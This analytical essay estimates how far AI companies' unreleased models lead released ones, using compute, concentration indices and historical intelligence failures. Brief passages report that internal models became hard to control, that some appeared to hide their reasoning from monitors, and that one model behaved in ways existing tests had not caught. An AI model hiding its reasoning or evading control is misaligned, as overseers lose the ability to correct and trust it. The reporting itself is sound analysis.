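Some unreleased models have become known through their results. The most famous results are the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's mathematical results of October and the cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December. Around May 2026 OpenAI also announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal model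 had found on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack and the others support the security of some lattice systems. These results set a minimum for what the models can do, and a checked proof can't be an exaggeration. But they don't show that released models couldn't have done the same. To establish that, someone would have to give a released model the same problem, the same expert help and the same amount of computing power. Computing power could make a large difference. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much of it as ordinary users do. That figure is rough, but even a factor of 100 would let a company try far more approaches to a proof than a customer could afford, so some of the apparent gap between unreleased and released models may come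 from computing power.

Timing how long released models take to match such a result is also difficult. Once a company has published a proof, later models may learn it during training. A fair test needs a new problem that is about as hard, and nobody can be sure how hard an unsolved problem is. By 5 December, only about two months had passed since OpenAI published its October results, so it was too early to conclude much from the fact that no released model had matched them.

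Companies also choose which results to publish. They have much more reason to announce that a model proved a famous theorem than to list the problems it failed to solve. They may hold back their most alarming results, or describe them vaguely and without exact dates, as in the cryptography statement.

A record-breaking model may not be the one that most employees use. The OpenAI model that disproved the conjecture was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI gave staff only limited, monitored access to it. After the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, the company paused access and wrote new tests.

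### What employees told Axios

The strongest claim about the size of the lead comes from Mills's sources, not from measurements. In the Axios article of 24 November, they called the unreleased models "far more powerful" and said that recent breakthroughs in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. They also said that the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some appeared to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. According to the sources, the models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

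The gap is probably real, given the number of sources and their agreement across two companies. In the quoted reply, an Anthropic spokesperson didn't dispute it, but said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

But the article doesn't name the models or give any test score, release date or number of months. "Far more powerful" could describe a model that solves a few more problems in every field or one that can run a research project alone. The sources may also have had different models in mind. Many of them were worried about safety, so they probably remembered the most impressive and frightening examples most easily.

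Their description is hard to reconcile with a lead of 1.7 months. Perhaps they exaggerated, or the index didn't measure what impressed them most. Both accounts could also be right if they were describing a model newer than Model 4, the newest in METR's list. More than a month passed between the end of Model 4's training and the Axios story, and Anthropic had been training a new internal model roughly every month or two, so a newer one may have existed by then. There is no comparable score for OpenAI to compare with the testimony.

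### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group co-founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without help from AI.

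The group started from two of METR's conclusions, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If AI contributed 80% of the extra speed, it alone would make progress 1 + 0.8, or 1.8, times as fast. If the causes multiply, it alone would make progress 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, times as fast. Both results are close to the group's figure, but METR called the 80% a guess and gave a wide range for the overall speed-up.

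In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in the group's forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. After the new result, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched it. In the median one, AI able to replace a company's best human researchers arrived in February 2027. The date moved later when the group also assumed that the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May, because this implied slower growth in AI's contribution.

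Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Some progress comes from using more chips, and AI assistance hadn't sped that up, so the part that comes from better methods must grow perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

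Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain from using internal models. The company had earlier reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. The two figures may not be comparable, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

Both analyses rely on METR's study, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation of it. Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the unredacted version. Both analyses also estimate how fast Anthropic is moving, but how far its internal models are ahead also depends on the delay before release. If a company always releases a model three months after its staff start using it, an internal speed-up of 1.7 times means that those three months contain as much progress as about five months did before.

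### What a month of lead is worth

A lead measured in months can therefore stay the same while the difference in capability grows. Time horizons make this easier to see. Kinniment and colleagues found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas METR's first study, in March 2025, had found a doubling time of about seven months. If internal models follow the same trend as public ones:

ratio of time horizons = 2<sup>lead ÷ doubling time</sup>

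| Hidden lead | Ratio at a 7-month doubling time | Ratio at a 3.6-month doubling time | Internal time horizon if the public one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 272 hours |

The 27 hours in the last column is the longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found for a public model on their new, harder tasks. An internal model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about one working week if it had a two-month lead, or nearly seven working weeks if it had a year's lead.

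At the faster pace, capability advances as much in six months as it did in almost a year at the older pace, so comparing historical gaps by length alone is misleading. GPT-4 spent longer inside OpenAI than Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic, but the field was moving more slowly then, so outsiders weren't necessarily further behind in capability.

These ratios describe the length of tasks, mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check. A model with ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as good at everything. The ratios could also be too low. They are based on the public rate of improvement, and if internal models are improving faster, each month adds more to their time horizon than the table suggests.

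### The likely range in 2026

For most of 2026, a lead of one to four months fits the evidence best. The lower end comes from Model 4's score, and the upper end from the time between first internal use and general release. The two guesses fall within this range, but they would be weak evidence without the scores and dates.

As of October, Anthropic's unreleased models look unlikely to be a year ahead of its released ones. METR had interviewed staff and seen scores for internal models, and the best one it listed had only just finished training. There is much less evidence about OpenAI and Google. METR tested their best internal models in February and March, but nobody outside the companies has published comparable scores since, so a six-month lead by December is harder to rule out at either company.

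There is no clear sign that unreleased models' lead over released ones grew in months between January and October, but it probably grew in capability because models were improving faster. Two months of progress added about 2.5 points on Anthropic's index at the pace before October 2025 and about 4.8 points at the later pace. By the end of November, employees at two companies were also describing models that they doubted anyone could safely release, which was reason to suspect a longer lead.

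If the leading companies stopped releasing frontier models but kept training them, the lead of unreleased models would grow by up to a month every month. Starting from a two-month lead, and at the current pace of progress, the best internal models could handle tasks ten times as long as the best released ones could after another ten months.

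## How well computing power predicts capability

Companies that stopped releasing frontier models would still need chips to train and run them, so outsiders could keep estimating how much compute each company had. Supporters of judging capability this way point out that the strongest models have generally taken the most compute. Sceptics reply that two companies with the same chips can use them for different things and with different skill.

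The disagreement is easier to follow in terms of effective compute, which is the compute a model received, adjusted for how well its developer used it:

effective compute = total compute × share given to the model × efficiency of the methods

Methods with an efficiency of 3 need a third as much compute as the baseline methods to get the same result.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s. At 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. If OpenAI used 5% of that to train one model, the training compute would be 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If OpenAI's methods are also three times as efficient as a year earlier, the model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The 5% and the threefold gain are assumptions, and outsiders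 know much less about them than about the number of chips.

Outsiders estimate a company's total compute from its power capacity, accounts and data centres, and the estimates are most certain for companies that disclose their power use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI extends by a factor of about 1.3 on either side of its central estimate. The factor is 1.6 for Google DeepMind, because Epoch has to guess how much of Google's compute goes to the lab, and its first guess is half.

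### How companies divide their compute

A company divides its compute between serving customers and research and development (R&D). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024. Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for customers in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40.

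Only a small part of the R&D compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
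| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. An unreleased frontier model would be part of OpenAI's other 90%, along with thousands of small tests, so outsiders can't infer its size from the total.

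These percentages are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would perform 18% of the operations. The percentages also cover all the models a company released in the period, so the share for any one model is smaller. Given these adjustments and the R&D split, 5% of total compute is a reasonable central guess for a flagship model, but 2% or 15% wouldn't be surprising.

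None of the figures separates out the compute that internal agents use. Even METR's study of Anthropic didn't settle how the company divides its compute. According to a summary by the visualisation group Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how compute was split between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusions.

### How fast methods improve

A threefold gain in efficiency a year is a common estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted the relation:

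capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared small and large models from the same family, which shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. They attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate was a sixfold gain in efficiency a year, but the plausible range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. Much of this uncertainty came from having only three suitable families, all from Meta, one of which gave a much lower *k* than the others.

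The gains from better algorithms also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with experiments on small models. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain over the decade might have been only 20-fold. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

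This weakens the simple formula, because efficiency varies with the amount of compute. It also makes yearly averages a poor guide to one company's progress. If progress comes mostly from a few large steps, a company that has privately found the next one could be far more efficient than the average suggests, even with the same chips.

### How closely scores follow training compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), the largest recent comparison of released models, gives evidence both for and against using computing power to predict capability. It compares the training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

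Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Much of the remaining variation was specific to individual models. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. An outsider who knew the training compute of a typical model in this sample would have had only a rough idea of its score.

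Compute looks much more important at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They got that figure by breaking down the scores of the best model in an early period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in a late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute had grown about 5,000-fold between the two, so it was bound to account for the largest share. The result is good evidence that frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, but it doesn't show that compute can be used to rank two frontier models from the same month.

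Ranking the leading companies by compute is more reliable if they use it about equally efficiently. The regression implies that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had average efficiencies within a factor of about 2.2 of one another, but the estimates are very imprecise. Extra compute also seemed to help less among the larger half of the major developers' models, where a tenfold increase would raise a score of 50% to about 61%, compared with 69% in the full sample.

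The data have two other weaknesses. OpenAI and its closest rivals don't publish training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for many of the large closed models, though compute remained the main driver of frontier progress when they left those models out. They also excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) also leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, for lack of compute estimates. The evidence is therefore weakest for reasoning models, which now lead the field.

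### How the errors combine

Suppose outsiders know a company's total compute to within a factor of 1.3, and its share and efficiency each to within a factor of 3. Knowing efficiency only to within a factor of 3 is about the same as not knowing whether the company's methods are a year ahead of the usual trend or a year behind it.

The worst case is that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, which gives 1.3 × 3 × 3, or nearly 12. If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. Because the quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

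(ln 1.3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)² = 0.069 + 1.207 + 1.207 = 2.483

√2.483 = 1.576, and e<sup>1.576</sup> ≈ 4.8

The true effective compute could be 4.8 times the estimate or less than a quarter of it. Counting the chips perfectly would only reduce that factor from 4.8 to 4.7. Learning the share exactly would reduce it to 3.1, which is a good argument for asking companies to disclose the share.

The error in efficiency may be larger than a factor of 3. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread, which is a factor of 6.4 on either side of the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Using 6.4 instead of 3 raises the combined error to a factor of 8.8. But their sample includes many small and specialised models, and frontier runs are probably more consistent. The errors in computing power and efficiency may also not be independent. A company short of chips has a strong reason to improve its methods, while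 one with plenty can run more experiments to find better ones.

Under Ho and colleagues' relation, with their average *k* of 0.168, a 4.8-fold error in effective compute corresponds to about 0.26 on their scale. Frontier models had been gaining 0.55 a year, so the estimate could be off by nearly six months in either direction, or about three if progress is now twice as fast. The hidden lead was probably between one and four months for most of 2026, so estimates from compute are generally too rough to detect it.

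### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro in the company's own tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, scored 73.3%. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

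At the usual threefold yearly gain, five months of progress would account for a factor of only 1.6. An outsider couldn't have predicted the remaining factor of about seven from the trend. Some people then mistook the cost of the final run, about $5.6 million, for the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

By contrast, compute overpredicted the performance of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the model took about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than any other in their data. For a model with that much compute and the usual efficiency of OpenAI's methods at the time, their regression would predict a score of about 90% on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-4.5 scored 85%. Part of the gap may come from an overestimate of its compute.

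GPT-4.5 was clearly better than its predecessor GPT-4o, but it scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier. GPT-5 scored 2.65, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch treats GPT-5 as an exception, because each earlier generation had used around 100 times as much training compute as the last, and it expected that growth to resume. Even so, someone ranking OpenAI's models by training compute in August 2025 would have put GPT-5, the best of them, below the much weaker GPT-4.5.

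### Compute that a company uses after training

o1-mini did so well partly because it used more compute on each question. A reasoning model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so the same weights can solve harder problems when they have longer to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with the traditional approach of improving a model mainly through more training compute and data.

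Running many agents has a similar effect when someone can check the answers. If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and 500 have a 99% chance. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. It is smaller still for work such as choosing a research strategy, where nobody can quickly tell which of the 500 answers is best.

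A company's capability therefore depends on how much compute it uses to run its best model, as well as how much it used to train that model. Suppose customers use 50% of a company's chips and internal agents use 5%. If the company moves a tenth of the customers' chips to the agents, it doubles the agents' compute. The total stays the same, so an outsider watching by satellite would see no change. Charnock and colleagues note that running a model with more compute can raise its capability far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

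The agents may also improve the company's methods, which makes its next training run more efficient. The company is then using part of its compute to get more out of the rest, and an outsider who assumes efficiency improves at a steady rate would miss this.

### Ranking companies, setting limits and spotting sudden shifts

Compute estimates can still rank companies when the differences are large. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, and differences in share and efficiency are unlikely to reverse that gap. Ranking works much less well among the leaders. If two companies' estimates are each off by an independent factor of 4.8, the ratio between them has an error of about a factor of 9. That is larger than any gap among the five developers Epoch tracks. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute of the five, but only 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the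 least.

Outsiders couldn't have judged from Meta's compute alone how far its models were behind. Epoch's central estimate of Meta's compute was only 16% below the one for Anthropic, yet by November 2026 the top two models on Epoch's index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's position had probably changed since the estimate, though, because its spending on compute had been growing fourfold a year.

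A company's total compute sets a firm limit on the number of operations it can perform, but a looser limit on capability. Suppose a secretive developer had 1% of OpenAI's compute and used 80% of its chips to train one model, while OpenAI used 5% of its own chips to train another. The developer's training run would be 16% as large as OpenAI's. It could still match OpenAI's model if its methods were about six times as efficient, which DeepSeek's example makes conceivable. Matching the number of agents OpenAI could run would be much harder, because running agents takes chips continuously.

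The limit also becomes less useful over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of compute to detect the training of a model with a given capability. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in four years.

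Outsiders can see a sudden shift in capability coming if it depends on a new data centre, but they may get no warning if it comes from a new method. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues tested whether a similar analysis could detect such an acceleration promptly. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. It also relies on benchmark scores, so it can't detect an acceleration in models whose scores stay private.

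Anthropic's recent speed-up is a harder case. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, so an outsider following training compute would have missed it. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments matters too. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses this formula:

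software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling labour alone would make software progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling compute as well would make it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's tentative 80%. If Tadepalli is right, rapid growth in R&D compute could have been a warning sign. Outsiders can see that Anthropic is buying far more compute, but unless they know how much of it goes to experiments, they can't tell this kind of acceleration from a rise in customer demand.

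## Whether concentration can be calculated from what remains visible

Outsiders might be able to tell that one company is far ahead without precisely estimating each company's capability. Judging by released models, none seems to be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the leading ones "nearly indistinguishable", and the OECD finds that models stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. Optimists think outsiders could adjust this picture to account for unreleased models by combining several imperfect signals, but sceptics think the errors are too large for the result to mean much.

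### Four firms that look equal

Four firms that sell equally good models appear to score 2,500 on the Herfindahl index. If one firm secretly has three times the capability of each of the others, its true share is 50% and theirs are 16.7% each:

50² + 3 × 16.7² ≈ 3,333

Now suppose outsiders estimate that the four are equal, but each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the firms really are equal, the score is 2,500. In the worst case, outsiders have underestimated one firm by a factor of 3 and overestimated the other three by the same factor. That firm then has nine times the capability of each rival, or 75% of the total:

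75² + 3 × 8.3² ≈ 5,833

The worst case is unlikely, because all four errors would have to reach their limits in the right directions. But the range includes both an even field and a firm with three quarters of all frontier capability, so outsiders couldn't use the index to tell them apart. With the 4.8-fold error in estimates of effective compute, the index's upper limit would be about 7,870.

Errors can also make a market look more concentrated than it is. Four firms can't score less than 2,500, so if they are equal, mistakes can only raise the score. An outsider who overestimated two of four equal firms by a factor of 3 and underestimated the other two by the same factor would calculate a score of 4,100 and report a duopoly. An error that changes every firm's estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the score, because it cancels out of the shares.

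### A score for computing power

Concentration of computing power is easier to calculate. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 25.8% |
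| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19.4% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% |

The shares give a score of about 2,220, not far above the 2,000 that five equal developers would get. The score could be anywhere from about 2,060 to 2,810 if each figure can vary across its full range. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that none of the five had most of the group's computing power.

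Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which here is 4.5. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bottlenecks, uses the same conversion and notes that American merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Any market with five firms or fewer is above that threshold, so the label doesn't show whether one AI developer dominates the others.

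The score also depends on what counts as the market. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million. Measured against that total, the five add only about 210 to the score. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives AI models a score equivalent to 360, as if nearly 28 equal firms shared the market. But it counted business ties among 1,204 companies, and a company can have many customers and partners without being near the frontier.

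### How the unit changes the answer

The choice of unit can matter as much as the errors. Suppose four firms have the same number of chips, but one has an internal model six months ahead of the others' best and does research twice as fast. At the recent pace of progress, the index could take any of these values:

| Unit | Leader | Each rival | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2,500 |
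| Epoch Capabilities Index | 178 points | 163.5 points | About 2,500 |
| Research speed | 2 | 1 | 2,800 |
| Time horizon | 86 hours | 27 hours | About 3,440 |

The Herfindahl index calculated from Epoch Capabilities Index scores is close to meaningless, because the Epoch scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 150 points from every score would raise the Herfindahl figure to about 2,840 without changing anything about the models.

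The best of the other units depends on why someone is measuring concentration. Computing power is most useful for estimating how many agents a firm can run, research speed for judging whether a lead will grow, and time horizons for judging what work a firm can automate now. Someone could pick whichever unit would reassure or alarm the public, so a concentration score is of little use unless its author says which unit it uses and why.

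### Combining independent signals

Combining signals can reduce the errors. If *n* independent estimates of a quantity are each uncertain by a factor *f*, their geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of:

*f*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>

Combining four estimates, each with an error factor of 3, would reduce the error factor to √3, or 1.7. For four firms that look equal, the possible concentration scores would then run from 2,500 to 3,333. Outsiders could rule out one firm having three quarters of all capability, but could not quite rule out one having three times the capability of each rival.

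Signals can also help to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular company has a model six months ahead of everyone else's. Suppose the chance is 10% to begin with, or odds of 1 to 9. An analyst then reports a jump in the company's spending on internal computing, which is four times as likely if the model exists. A journalist also reports that employees are talking about a breakthrough. There is a 50% chance of such a story if the model exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so the story is five times as likely if it exists. If the two signals are independent:

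1/9 × 4 × 5 = 20/9, or a probability of 69%

But if the employees based their conclusions only on the analyst's report, both signals come from one source. The story then adds no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

Even a suspicion that two signals share a source makes the second much weaker evidence. If there is a 50% chance that the story only repeats the analyst's report, and would have appeared whether or not the model exists, the story is (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.4, times as likely to appear if the model exists as if it doesn't. The probability that the model exists is then only 38%. Outsiders may therefore learn more by tracing the sources of the signals they already have than by collecting another one.

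Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in two ways. It gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the company's disclosed power capacity and 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. The close match is reassuring, although the power and spending figures probably both came from inside OpenAI.

The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of what OpenAI had. This figure is a rival's guess, given to investors OpenAI wanted to impress. It also fits badly with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch estimates from physical evidence that two Amazon campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, on top of the chips it rented elsewhere, which is consistent with a total above one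 million.

The concentration score can be nearly right even when the ranking of companies is wrong. If Anthropic really had only 42% of OpenAI's computing power, it would fall from third place to fourth, behind Meta, but the score would rise only from 2,220 to about 2,320.

Chips smuggled into China are harder to count because the smugglers hid them. Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, about 530,000 based on chips missing from legal supply chains and about 700,000 based on sellers on China's grey market. It then averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the first, and got a narrower range than either method gave alone. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent, and Epoch thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

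Neither method removes the main uncertainty, which is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If investigators detect 80% of it, the nearly 300,000 chips in known allegations imply a total of about 375,000. If they detect 10%, the total is closer to three million, before allowing for false allegations. Epoch based its central guess of 25% on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. In those fields, someone eventually measured what investigators had missed, but nobody has done that for secret AI models.

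### What happens when companies and states know they are watched

A signal is most useful before the people it describes know that anyone is using it. *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases from Epoch AI, includes a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose 50% of companies with a secret project advertise for a certain specialist, and 10% of companies without one do. Companies with a project are then five times as likely to post the advertisement. If companies without a project posted enough decoys to raise the 10% to 40%, those with one would be only 1.25 times as likely to post it.

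Decoys like these cost almost nothing, but a fake data centre the size of Colossus 2 would cost billions of dollars, so outsiders should trust physical evidence more when a company or state has a reason to exaggerate. Physical evidence is less reliable when a company or state wants to hide what it has. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that satellites can reliably detect ordinary data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, however, fits in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside.

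A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An operator who knew analysts were looking for this mismatch could put the chips in a much larger building. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, a site with 100,000 could complete a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, less than a tenth of the estimate for a run using all of Colossus 2.

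The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what governments could find if they cooperated. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement that includes audits of chip factories and data centres. In this scenario, they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

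Research is easier to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. To learn about new methods, outsiders therefore depend more on documents and what people tell them, which are easier to fake than physical evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important.

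Secrecy has a drawback for the company too. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to learn what it could do, because outsiders couldn't try it.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when they had to estimate how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets had successfully tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Analysts knew the missile worked, but they had little evidence of how many the Soviets had deployed.

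An official 1959 estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), written by an analyst who took part in later reviews. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 as 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme.

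Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute the error to Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that his country was ahead, and hiding the launchers made Soviet boasts harder to disprove. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the Soviets also knew which data the Americans wanted and did all they could to withhold them.

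In early 1960 a small group drawn from several agencies had already reviewed the Air Force's existing evidence for missile sites and found only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. This raised doubts about the "missile gap", but the gap remained an issue in that year's presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won after blaming the Eisenhower administration for it.

Photographs from U-2 spy planes and then Corona satellites did most to settle the question. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut the estimate of intercontinental launchers to between 10 and 25. The earlier projection had been about 6 to 20 times too high, and the United States was ahead. The new evidence also supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, so the analysts hadn't overestimated both types.

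The photographs worked well because launch sites were large and resembled the installations at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for. The photographs gave good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas, and the upper figure of 25 allowed for missed sites. The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

Assuming that a company with a huge data centre must have a much stronger model is the same kind of mistake as the one made by analysts who inferred hundreds of missiles from a successful test. Satellite photographs corrected the missile estimates, but the mistake about AI is harder to correct this way because a satellite can photograph the data centre but not the model.

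### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

American agencies have both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, partly because they hadn't detected a coordinated programme and took that as evidence that little was happening. After the Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed a programme much larger and more advanced than any intelligence agency had thought.

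According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the official American inquiry into the later failure, this experience influenced the agencies' judgement for the next decade. By October 2002 they wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons.

Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They counted both confirming and contradictory evidence in favour of their theory, so almost nothing could disprove it.

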